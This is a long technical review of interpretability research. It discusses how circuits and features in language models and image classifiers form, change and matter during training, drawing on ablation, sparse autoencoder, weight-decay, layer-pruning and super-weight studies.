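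The study makes a good case that early experience can leave lasting, useful structure in the lowest layers of a network whose capacity to learn stays the same. It gives weaker support to the claim that this structure lasts because later layers depend on it, since the researchers kept all the weights when the language changed and never varied how much depended on the first four layers. The claim could be tested by resetting layers 5 to 12 and the decoder to random values when the language changes. If it is right, the traces of early experience in layers 1 to 4 should then fade faster and further than in an intact network.

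## Does a component that becomes necessary stay necessary?

If later parts hold earlier ones in place, a component that a network needs early in training should still be necessary at the end. Subject-verb agreement in Pythia is a good test case because the models learn it early and never lose it for long. For example, a model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Yao and colleagues tracked agreement in pythia-1b and in ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m with different random seeds.

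### One ability, changing parts

The median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9% at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 91.7% at the end. Pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, although its average agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The errors in the final models come from sentences with openings such as "The guard near the doctors", where the second noun differs in number from the subject.

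The parts behind this fairly steady ability changed a great deal. Yao and colleagues ranked the feed-forward neurons at the subject by gradient attribution and looked for the smallest top-ranked group whose necessity (the share of the gap that mean ablation removes) and sufficiency both reached 50%. They also scored each attention head at the last word by whichever of its two measures was lower. These are the results for pythia-1b, where head 15.7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero:

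| Step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 | Neurons in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

At step 5,000, averaging out head 15.7 removed more than half of the agreement gap. By the end of training, a head that had barely mattered at step 2,000 produced most of the gap. In between, the three heads all contributed, which helps explain how the model could switch heads without losing the ability. If two heads' contributions add up to 3, the prediction is the same whether they contribute 3 and 0 or 1 and 2, so one head can gradually take over from the other.

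The neuron counts are estimates interpolated between powers of two, so the rise from 21 to 41 may mean little, but the fall from hundreds to dozens is clear. In the eight pythia-410m seeds without loss spikes, the group shrank from 345–766 neurons to 6–58. The network came to depend more on the neurons that remained. In pythia-1b, the 16 top-ranked neurons' share of the necessity that a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the heads rose from 12% at step 2,000 to 52% at the end of training.

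### The neurons persist while the head changes

Pythia-1b's group of important neurons had 42 members at step 8,000. At step 18,000 it had 21, all of them from the earlier 42, and 18 of those 21 were still in the final group of 31. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through head 15.7. Later, many acted through both 15.7 and 13.7, and by the end most acted through 13.7.

A neuron does not have to change for this to happen, because head 13.7 could take over by learning to read a signal already in the residual stream. The two early heads took the number almost entirely from the subject's position, whereas head 13.7 also takes it from the preposition. The preposition's contribution more than quadrupled after step 18,000, to about half the subject's.

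In the fully trained pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the main channel to 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural subjects and stay near zero for singular ones. Head 13.7 carries the signal to the last word, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 affect the verb form. Three of these favour the correct form and five oppose it. This circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The same head with all the feed-forward neurons along that route, about 6,000 times as many, has a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%.

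The circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia but fails when an adverb comes just before the verb. It is only part of the mechanism. The researchers chose and pruned its neurons partly by hand, and head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal.

The leading head changed in six of the ten pythia-410m seeds and stayed the same in four, though no seed kept the same top three. Two of the six had loss spikes late in training, and afterward almost none of their important neurons were the same: the final group included none of the 12 earlier neurons in one seed and only one of the 35 in the other. The first seed kept its agreement ability through the spike, while the second lost much of the ability and relearned it. A network can therefore rebuild agreement from different neurons, but in these runs it took a large disturbance to replace the old ones.

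Yao and colleagues suggest that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for the sparse one, but they did not test this. One test would be to keep heads 15.7 and 15.2 from carrying number early in training and see whether head 13.7 still takes over.

### Stable steps in a changing circuit

Researchers had seen heads exchange roles before. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through Pythia's training. In the model with 160 million weights, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9 raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this behaviour late in training as head 11.0 was showing more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed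 roughly level.

Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the models still solved the Mary and John sentences in the same way. In the finished model, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer the name movers away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much of the effect at each of these steps came from heads of the expected type. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer, and they did not shift dramatically. The researchers concluded that the algorithm remains stable while its components change.

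That conclusion depends on the level of description. The researchers selected heads at each checkpoint by what they did at that point, so they did not count it as a change of algorithm when one name mover replaced another. The results for subject-verb agreement match at this level, because the steps are the same whichever head carries the subject's grammatical number.

The finer analysis also shows circuits shrinking over training. Tigges and colleagues found no clear pattern in circuit size, but their circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so a block with 500 relevant neurons counted the same as one with five. They also caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

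### When the strategy itself is replaced

Training can also replace the algorithm. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label a handwritten character that followed eight labeled ones. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label, a form of in-context learning. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

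The researchers tested which strategy a network used by giving it sequences with random new labels, where only copying works. Accuracy on this test rose and later faded away, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experimenters missed the decline because they stopped at 500,000 steps, whereas these runs lasted up to 50 million. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, but adding more classes slowed it.

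Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a two-layer version with two labelled characters in each sequence. The strategy that eventually dominated was a hybrid. The network has learned which label belongs to a character, and it finds that label in the sequence and copies it, even if the label now follows the wrong character.

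Both strategies use the second layer to attend to a label and copy it, but the heads in the first layer switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved as it had originally, except those from the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing. So the first layer changed to support the new strategy, while the second layer, which takes its input from the first, stayed much the same.

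The shared second layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all, even though it is eventually replaced. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the final second layer from the ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues also tried second layers from networks trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. These helped if they were taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier and later ones didn't help, the later ones probably because they had become too specialized.

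Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, the network was locked into it, and in-context learning no longer emerged even on data that allowed both strategies. The outcome also depended on the data, since in-context learning persisted when the matching character in the sequence was the identical image. These experiments used small networks on artificial tasks and do not show that large language models lose in-context learning.

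### How firmly are early parts held in place?

Head 15.7 and the first layer's original role count against a strong form of entrenchment, in which later dependence makes an early structure permanent. The parts that lasted, such as the plural-detecting neurons and the second layer's copying, were useful before and after the change. Dependence may have preserved them, but they may have lasted, like the traces of German, simply because they still worked well enough.

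Growing dependence does not make a component permanent either. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's loss on one code construct reached its floor within the first 4% of training. The model came to depend more and more on whichever neurons currently carried the construct, but the set of neurons carrying it never stabilized. In most of the agreement models, by contrast, the neurons persisted. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

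A model may keep representing a feature while changing which neurons represent it. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features through 32 snapshots of two Pythia models, allowing each feature's direction to differ between snapshots. In the smaller model, most features that formed during training were present in over 60% of the snapshots. That is close to the maximum for a feature that first appears around step 1,000, as many do, because only 21 of the 32 snapshots come from that step or later. However, the features' directions kept rotating, and on an agreement task, three different features each made the largest contribution at different points in training.

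Attention sinks are an exception to the turnover. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares ten checkpoints from each of three models with roughly one billion weights. The set of heads that continue repeated sequences changed in all three models, but no head that became a sink stopped being one. In Pythia, the number of sink heads grew from 7 to 63, out of 128 heads in total.

One possible reason is that heads can substitute for one another in continuing a sequence, whereas one head's sink can't suppress another head's output. The comparison doesn't test this.

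### What weight decay should remove

Weight decay should eventually remove parts that have no effect on the loss, including pairs that only cancel each other out. In the toy model, it halves a weight about every 69,000 steps. At that rate, 24% of a weight would remain after Pythia's 143,000 steps. If a part's effect is the product of three such weights, only about 1% of the effect would remain. A finished model could therefore contain sizeable leftovers or hardly any.

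Weight decay also influences how many parts share a useful job. Suppose that one or two routes must contribute a total of 8, and that each route's contribution is the product of the weights along it. Weight decay favours small squared weights, so the cheaper arrangement is the one with the lower sum of squares:

| Weights multiplied along each route | One route contributes 8 | Two routes contribute 4 each |
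|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.1 |

With three weights per route, a single route needs three weights of 2, whose squares sum to 12. Two routes need six weights of about 1.59, whose squares sum to about 15.1. So weight decay spreads a load across single weights, as in the toy model, but favours concentrating it on one route when each route is a longer chain.

The path from a plural-detecting neuron through a head to the verb is such a chain. Weight decay might therefore be one reason agreement in pythia-1b became concentrated in one head and fewer neurons. But Yao and colleagues did not explain this concentration or vary weight decay, and weights in a real model also serve many other tasks.

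Weight decay should leave a component in place if removing it would raise the loss by more than it would lower the weight penalty. This can favour a general rule over memorized facts. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that a penalty on squared weights, which works much like weight decay, reduced the fading of in-context learning and perhaps eliminated it. Memorization seemed to fade instead, possibly because a single copying rule needs less total weight than 1,600 stored labels.

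*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found that weight decay made attention heads considerably more alike across random seeds. Weight decay may do this by erasing traces of the random starting weights, but similarity between seeds is only indirect evidence of that.

### Identifying a vestigial part

Saphra suggested that BERT's grammatical heads might be vestigial, meaning once useful but now obsolete. Ablating a part of the finished network can't show whether it is vestigial, because removing an obsolete part can still do damage, and a part with no effect on one task may be useful for another.

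Stronger evidence that a component is no longer necessary would come from three tests. Ablating it at an earlier checkpoint should harm the ability it once supported. In the finished network, patching should show that it no longer carries the relevant information. Ablating it there, together with any components that cancel its output, should do no harm on the original task or on ordinary text.

The experimenters could then delete the part and continue training. If the part was vestigial, the loss should recover without the part returning or a replacement forming. The massive activation that returned within a few hundred steps would not count as vestigial by this test. Recovery of the loss alone would be weak evidence that a part was vestigial, because the loss may also recover after a useful part is deleted if training produces a replacement.

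Head 15.7 in pythia-1b meets the first condition because it was once important for agreement, and it nearly meets the second because it now carries little of the signal. It may still have other functions, and Yao and colleagues did not look for parts that cancel its output.

The first layer in the two-layer network from 2025 looks like a better candidate, because the network needs it to carry out the hybrid strategy, which a one-layer network can also learn. Removing the layer's influence on the information the second layer copies lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, and removing its influence on the keys the second layer matches against lowered it to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The layer is not vestigial, however, because its heads had taken on a new role that the second layer uses.

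### Why a circuit can go out of date

A circuit describes a network at one checkpoint, and further training can change which heads belong to it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a head selected for its role in a finished 160-million-weight model. The share of the head's attention on an item's second mention rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000. A researcher who studied only the earlier checkpoint would have had little reason to include the head in the circuit.

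Working backwards from the finished model causes a different error, because it leaves out heads that once had the role and lost it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* finds that most of the final heads appear within about the first 1% of training. That figure covers only the heads that lasted, so it doesn't show that the circuit is nearly complete by then.

Some apparent changes also come from the measurements. Necessity and sufficiency both involve dividing by the agreement gap, so they are unstable early in training, when the gap is close to zero. Li and Subramani had a related problem when they tracked circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. For most of that training, accuracy on three tasks was near chance, so ablation could hardly lower it. On a multiple-choice task about colours, accuracy eventually reached 93 to 98%, but ablating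 a random set of components then did as much damage as ablating a circuit made of the top 10%. Ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set when the circuit was made of the top 30%.

A circuit can keep its components through further training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a model with 124 million weights whose training data switched partway through from one collection of web text to a similar one. The five heads that continued repeated sequences all kept that role. Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits in larger models tended to keep more of the same components, though one task's circuit still changed significantly late in training. After further training, researchers can reasonably start with the hypothesis that a known circuit still follows the same steps, but they need to test again which heads carry them out.

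## Are the components that people can interpret the ones the network needs?

Researchers looking for the components that produce a behaviour often start with ones that are easy to describe, such as a neuron that is active only on pictures of cats. But they can know what a neuron responds to without knowing whether the network needs that response, and easily described components have often turned out to matter less than they seemed to.

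### Neurons that respond to a single class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how selective each unit of an image classifier was with how much damage its removal did. They defined

selectivity = (highest − rest) / (highest + rest),

where "highest" is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and "rest" is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 6/10, or 0.6. A neuron active only on cats scores 1, and one that is equally active on every class scores 0.

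They then set each unit to zero and measured the rise in loss on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to raise the loss less than removing an unselective one. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, selective units mattered no more than others.

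Overall loss may be the wrong measure of a unit's importance, since a neuron that responds to cats should matter mainly for recognizing cats. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a reanalysis that instead used the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. By this measure, removing more selective units did somewhat more damage, but the correlation between selectivity and damage was weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

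Redundancy is another difficulty, because if ten neurons respond to cats, removing one may do nothing even if the network needs the group. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, and another in which language model units selective for linguistic features mattered more than less selective ones. The 2018 result therefore shows that class selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but not that selective neurons are useless.

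### Training for and against selectivity

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training reduces:

training loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting. These are some results for an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet:

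| Setting | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Selectivity penalized (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Selectivity penalized more (α = −3) | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

Accuracy fell only when the penalty pushed selectivity below about 0.10. In a second network, trained on the ten-class photographs, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested. At α = 5, the 18-layer network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

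A network trained with the penalty could still detect cats through a combination of neurons instead of a single one. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations of neurons, and found that the penalty had reduced their selectivity too.

These networks did not need much class selectivity to learn their task. However, the experiments covered only image classifiers and excluded the final layer, which has to be selective because it outputs the class. They also don't explain why ordinary training produces selective neurons. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) examines one possible explanation, that these neurons matter mainly early in training.

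### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons may simply be the wrong units to examine. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that several neurons share. Two neurons can represent three features in this way:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

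If only A is active, multiplying the two neurons' activations by the matching numbers in each feature's row and adding the products gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A later neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs can therefore pick out A. Each feature has its own direction, even though neither neuron stands for a single feature. The arrangement relies on few features being active at once, because the activations cancel if all three are equally active.

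A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. Researchers train it to rebuild a layer's activation vector x from a large set of directions d, of which only a few are in use at a time:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where most of the strengths f are zero. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers describe it by looking at the text on which its strength is high. To ablate feature i, they subtract fᵢdᵢ from x and let the rest of the model run.

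### Ten features for ten names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small autoencoder on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, using 2,000 sentences like those about Mary and John. Each of the 16 names in the sentences had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated, wrong one. For ten of these features, Munigety compared the ratio between the two activations with the effect of ablation on sentences where the name was the right answer:

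| Name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in the right name's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.56, so the more selective features tended to matter less. But the sample is only ten features from one model and one task. If selectivity and effect were unrelated, a sample of this size would still show a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. Most of the correlation also comes from two features, Sid and Eve. Among the other eight, it is only −0.24. The table gives a reason not to rank features by selectivity, but it doesn't establish that highly selective features generally matter less.

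There is better evidence that the effects are small. Ablating fifteen name features together reduced the right name's average lead from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose correctly in 98.4% of sentences. Self-repair in later layers may have hidden part of the effect. The features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the layer's activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder.

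Munigety then reworded the sentences, for example changing "John gave" to "it was John who handed". The features were still active on the right names, but ablating them had less than half the effect, an average of 0.42 instead of 0.89. A feature can therefore still reliably indicate the right name when the model's answer depends on it much less.

### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using features that respond to a single word and its variants. They deleted these features one at a time in several language models and measured the change in the score of each feature's own token. For comparison, they deleted other features from the same autoencoder that were about as active.

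Single-token features have specific effects. In four experiments on two of Google's Gemma models, deleting these features lowered the token's score significantly more than deleting the comparison features in 77 of 102 tested layers. With three more combinations of model and autoencoder, the count was 178 of 208.

Most of the effects were small. Deleting a feature for a number or digit lowered the token's score by 0.52 on average, which cuts the token's odds by about 40%. For ordinary nouns, which made up half of the features tested, the average was 0.063, or about 6% of the odds, and only 13% of these features changed the score by more than 0.1. A layer's result can be significant even if no single feature has a large effect, because the test only shows that the average differs reliably from the comparison group. Cho and colleagues measured the score of one token rather than the loss, so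 the experiment doesn't show how much worse the model's predictions became.

The result depended on which autoencoder had found the features. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of autoencoders and in 18 of 25 with another. The model was the same, so the difference came from how each autoencoder divided up the model's activations. For example, one autoencoder might represent "Paris" with one feature of strength 6, and another with two similar features of strength 3. Deleting one feature would remove the whole signal in the first case and half of it in the second.

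Features from a third family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, seemed easy to replace. For 96 to 98% of them, the token's rank at that layer stayed within twice its earlier value after the feature was deleted, compared with 62 to 71% in most of the Gemma experiments. But Cho and colleagues used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so the difference could come from the models instead of the autoencoders.

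### Active but not important

An autoencoder divides up a network's activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights instead, in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction v of its input x and writes one direction u to its output, so its activation is

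activation = (length of u) × (v · x).

They also trained a second network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token, alone or with any others marked 0, should not change the model's output. Training enforced this by weakening random sets of unimportant subcomponents and by searching for the sets whose removal changed the output most.

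A subcomponent can be active without being important. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", a subcomponent that mostly responds to verbs had an activation of 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", with an importance of 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activation was 2.9 but its importance was 0. Bushnaq and colleagues give two general reasons for such cases. Later parts of the network may suppress what a subcomponent writes, and in superposition many directions overlap slightly, so an unrelated input can activate a subcomponent a little. Of about 10,000 subcomponents in use, only 205 had any importance at a typical token.

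Importance in this sense doesn't imply usefulness, either. The method requires that any combination of unimportant parts can be removed, so it has to mark two subcomponents as important even if they only cancel each other, like a and b in the toy model.

The same demand showed that an easily read circuit was incomplete. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that were enough to produce this answer. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the word "lost", and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six running, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for a harmful way to switch the other subcomponents partly back on, it fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same test. The six can produce the answer alone,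 but the full model also has pathways that favour other words, and it needs more subcomponents to suppress them.

Even in the larger set of unimportant parts, some combinations aren't safe to remove. A longer search found ways of weakening these parts that ruined the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, because a search can exploit meaningless interference between unused parts. But they expect that better methods could achieve more resistance than theirs did.

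### What a reconstruction leaves out

If a description of a network captured everything it needs, the network should run as well on the description as on the original. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with their subcomponents. They converted each loss into a share of training, the point at which the original model had reached the same loss:

| What ran | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
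|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Running only the important subcomponents raised the loss by 0.23 nats, to the level the model had reached after about an eighth of its training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small increase can cancel the improvement from many training steps.

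Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 that replaced one layer's activations with their reconstruction by an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed only as well as it would have after 10% of its training. The two models differ greatly in size and training, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but in both cases the reconstruction lacked much of what the model gained late in training. The missing part may consist of many small contributions that no one has described, each too weak to stand out in an ablation.

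### Readable features in random networks

Autoencoders find too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers often use a language model to write the descriptions. They score each description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to untrained transformers.

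Researchers trained autoencoders on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included the ordinary trained model, the model before its first training step, and versions whose trained weights had been replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random code each time a token occurred, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations.

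In many settings, especially in the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. Only the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, features from the random networks scored lower than those from the trained one.

A random network can't predict text, so it can't need its features for that task, and its readable features are by-products. Heap and colleagues suggest that they arise because text already has sparse structure, with each word appearing only occasionally, and random layers preserve or perhaps amplify that structure. The features also differed from learned ones in a way that the scores didn't measure. In every layer of the random networks, most features responded to only one token or a few. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

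So a good interpretability score is weak evidence that training produced a feature, and it isn't evidence for or against the network depending on that feature. A network can come to rely on a signal that its random starting weights already carried, such as which word is present, because that information is useful to any language model.

### Readable parts that the network does need

Some components are both easy to describe and load-bearing. The small agreement circuit in pythia-1b and Quirke and colleagues' German neuron are two examples.

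Bushnaq and colleagues found further cases when they removed subcomponents from the complete model. Removing one that carries femaleness from the word "princess" to the word "lost" changed the model's first choice of next word from "her" to "his". Removing two that favour closing angle brackets lowered the probability of ">" after "< u , v" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. In both cases the damage matches the description of what was removed, which is much better evidence than a general loss of performance.

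Another approach is to train networks to be easier to interpret. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, keeping nearly all the weights at zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. They found small circuits for simple tasks in computer code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit could do its task with everything outside it set to average values, and removing it from the intact model badly damaged performance on the task. In these networks, then, the parts people could interpret were also the necessary ones. However, a sparser network of the same size predicts text less well, and the result doesn't show that ordinary networks contain equally tidy circuits.

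A search for meaningful features could easily miss some of the components that a network relies on most. A neuron with the same activation on every class has a selectivity of exactly 0, however much the network relies on it. The massive activations in LLaMA2 are nearly constant in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues found a milder example in their model, a subcomponent in the last attention layer that acts like a constant offset. Removing the layer's other output subcomponents at the last word lowered the probability of the closing bracket only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the offset as well essentially destroyed the prediction. They suspect that the offset sets the typical size of later activations and does no sophisticated computation.

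### Does understanding a network require its training history?

Saphra's essay in The Gradient argues that researchers need evidence from training to explain why a network has the structure it has. Researchers can learn what each part of a finished network does now without that evidence, because the network's output depends only on its weights and its input, and so does the result of any ablation or patch. Two networks with identical weights respond identically to every such test, however they were trained.

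For the same reason, no such test can tell those pasts apart. The toy model with the loss ½(a + b)² has an exact example:

| Start | End | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 0 | a = 2.5, b = −2.5 | a caused the error, and b grew to cancel it |
| a = 0, b = −5 | a = 2.5, b = −2.5 | b caused the error, and a grew to cancel it |

In both cases a − b stays at 5 while a + b shrinks to 0, so training ends at the same point. In the first case a is the by-product and b the correction, and in the second the reverse is true. An experimenter who has only the finished network can show that a and b cancel each other, but not which came first.

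Real networks sometimes keep traces of earlier training, as the speech networks trained first on German did, but such traces are only suggestive evidence of a network's history.

Studying training also helps researchers decide what to test. If checkpoints show that two parts developed together, or that one changed soon after the other, the two are good candidates for ablating together. But a part's history can also be misleading. The first layer of Singh and colleagues' induction networks changed roles during training, so someone who knew only its original role would describe its present role wrongly.

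It is easy to confuse whether a trained network needs a component with how it came to need it. Ablation can test whether a particular network needs its selective neurons, but new training runs, like those of Leavitt and Morcos, are needed to test whether any network could learn the task without them. Similarly, ablation can measure how much a model depends on the coordinate that holds its largest massive activation, but not whether training with another seed would have put that activation in a different coordinate.

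## How easily does a trained network break when parts are removed or altered?

Engineers delete parts of trained networks to reduce computation, store their numbers less precisely to save memory, and edit their weights to change what they have learned. Most small changes do little harm. Many models can lose a whole layer and still predict text fairly well, but setting one particular weight to zero, out of about seven billion, leaves Llama-7B unable to write a sentence.

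### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, so that the residual stream skipped them. They also swapped neighbouring layers. Without any retraining, the altered models typically kept 72 to 95% of the original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping did less harm than deleting. If two successive layers add f and g to a stream h, the results are

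normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

first layer deleted: h + g(h).

If neither layer's output depends much on what the other adds, swapping them barely changes the total, whereas deleting one loses its whole contribution.

The first layer was an exception. Deleting or swapping it left the models with predictions spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the initial token codes, so without it the later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. The researchers suspect GPT-2 is more robust because OpenAI trained it with dropout and its layers each have fewer weights, but they didn't test either explanation.

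Accuracy on single tokens can hide larger failures. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing one layer can sharply lower scores in mathematics and programming while hardly affecting summaries. The most sensitive layers differed between Qwen and Mistral models, so a layer that one model family can lose may be necessary in another. The paper cites earlier researchers, including Gromov and colleagues (2024), who suggested that removing layers affects reasoning.

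Errors may accumulate over a long solution. If every one of 100 steps has to be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 37% of problems. At 95% per step, it solves 0.6%.

A layer can also matter without later computations depending on it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B can considerably change the current prediction but barely affects predictions at later positions. These layers seem to refine the answer mostly independently of one another. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds a related pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where skipping early layers usually disturbs the rest of the network more than skipping late ones. One model, ESM3, is a partial exception, because skipping layers in its first half also has fairly small effects.

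### Larger networks have more spare parts

Lad and colleagues cite a finding that about 70% of attention heads and 20% of feed-forward blocks could also be removed with minimal effect on the tasks tested. Models can lose more of their parts if they are then trained further. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes models that had 30 to 50% of their layers removed and then learned to produce numerical summaries of text with little loss in performance. That is an easier test than continuing to write text, because the shortened models had a new task and time to adjust.

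*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of spare capacity in image classifiers: prunable units, which a network can lose without much change in its output, and redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations in the same layer. In networks trained on ImageNet, doubling the number of units in each layer multiplied the paper's measure of redundancy by 1.79 to 2.20 and its measure of prunability by 3.15 to 3.86, so the number of prunable units grew faster than the total number of units.

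A redundant unit is not always safe to remove. Suppose a narrow network sends a unit's activation u to the output with a weight of 1. A wider network could contain two identical copies of the unit, with output weights of 50.5 and −49.5. These form a cancelling pair, like a and b in the toy model. Their sum is still u, but removing the second copy changes the output to 50.5u. Casper and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that redundant units need not be prunable.

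The size of the starting weights influenced which kind of spare capacity developed. In one type of image classifier, widening a network with small starting weights made it much more resistant to random removal of units. When the starting weights were larger, widening the network mainly made its units' activations more correlated and improved its resistance less.

### The super weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found single weights that some models can't work without. These super weights sit in the second matrix of a feed-forward block, which turns the neurons' activations into additions to the residual stream. The addition to coordinate j is

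yⱼ = sum over neurons k of (weight from k to j) × xₖ,

where xₖ is the activation of neuron k.

Yu and colleagues found super weights by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where one neuron's activation and one output coordinate were both exceptionally large. If neuron k has an activation of 400 and its weight to output coordinate j is 2, it contributes 800 to that coordinate. If the other neurons together contribute only about 1, nearly all of the output there comes from this one weight, so the positions of the two spikes identify it. The researchers then set the weight to zero and repeated the search until the large spikes had mostly disappeared.

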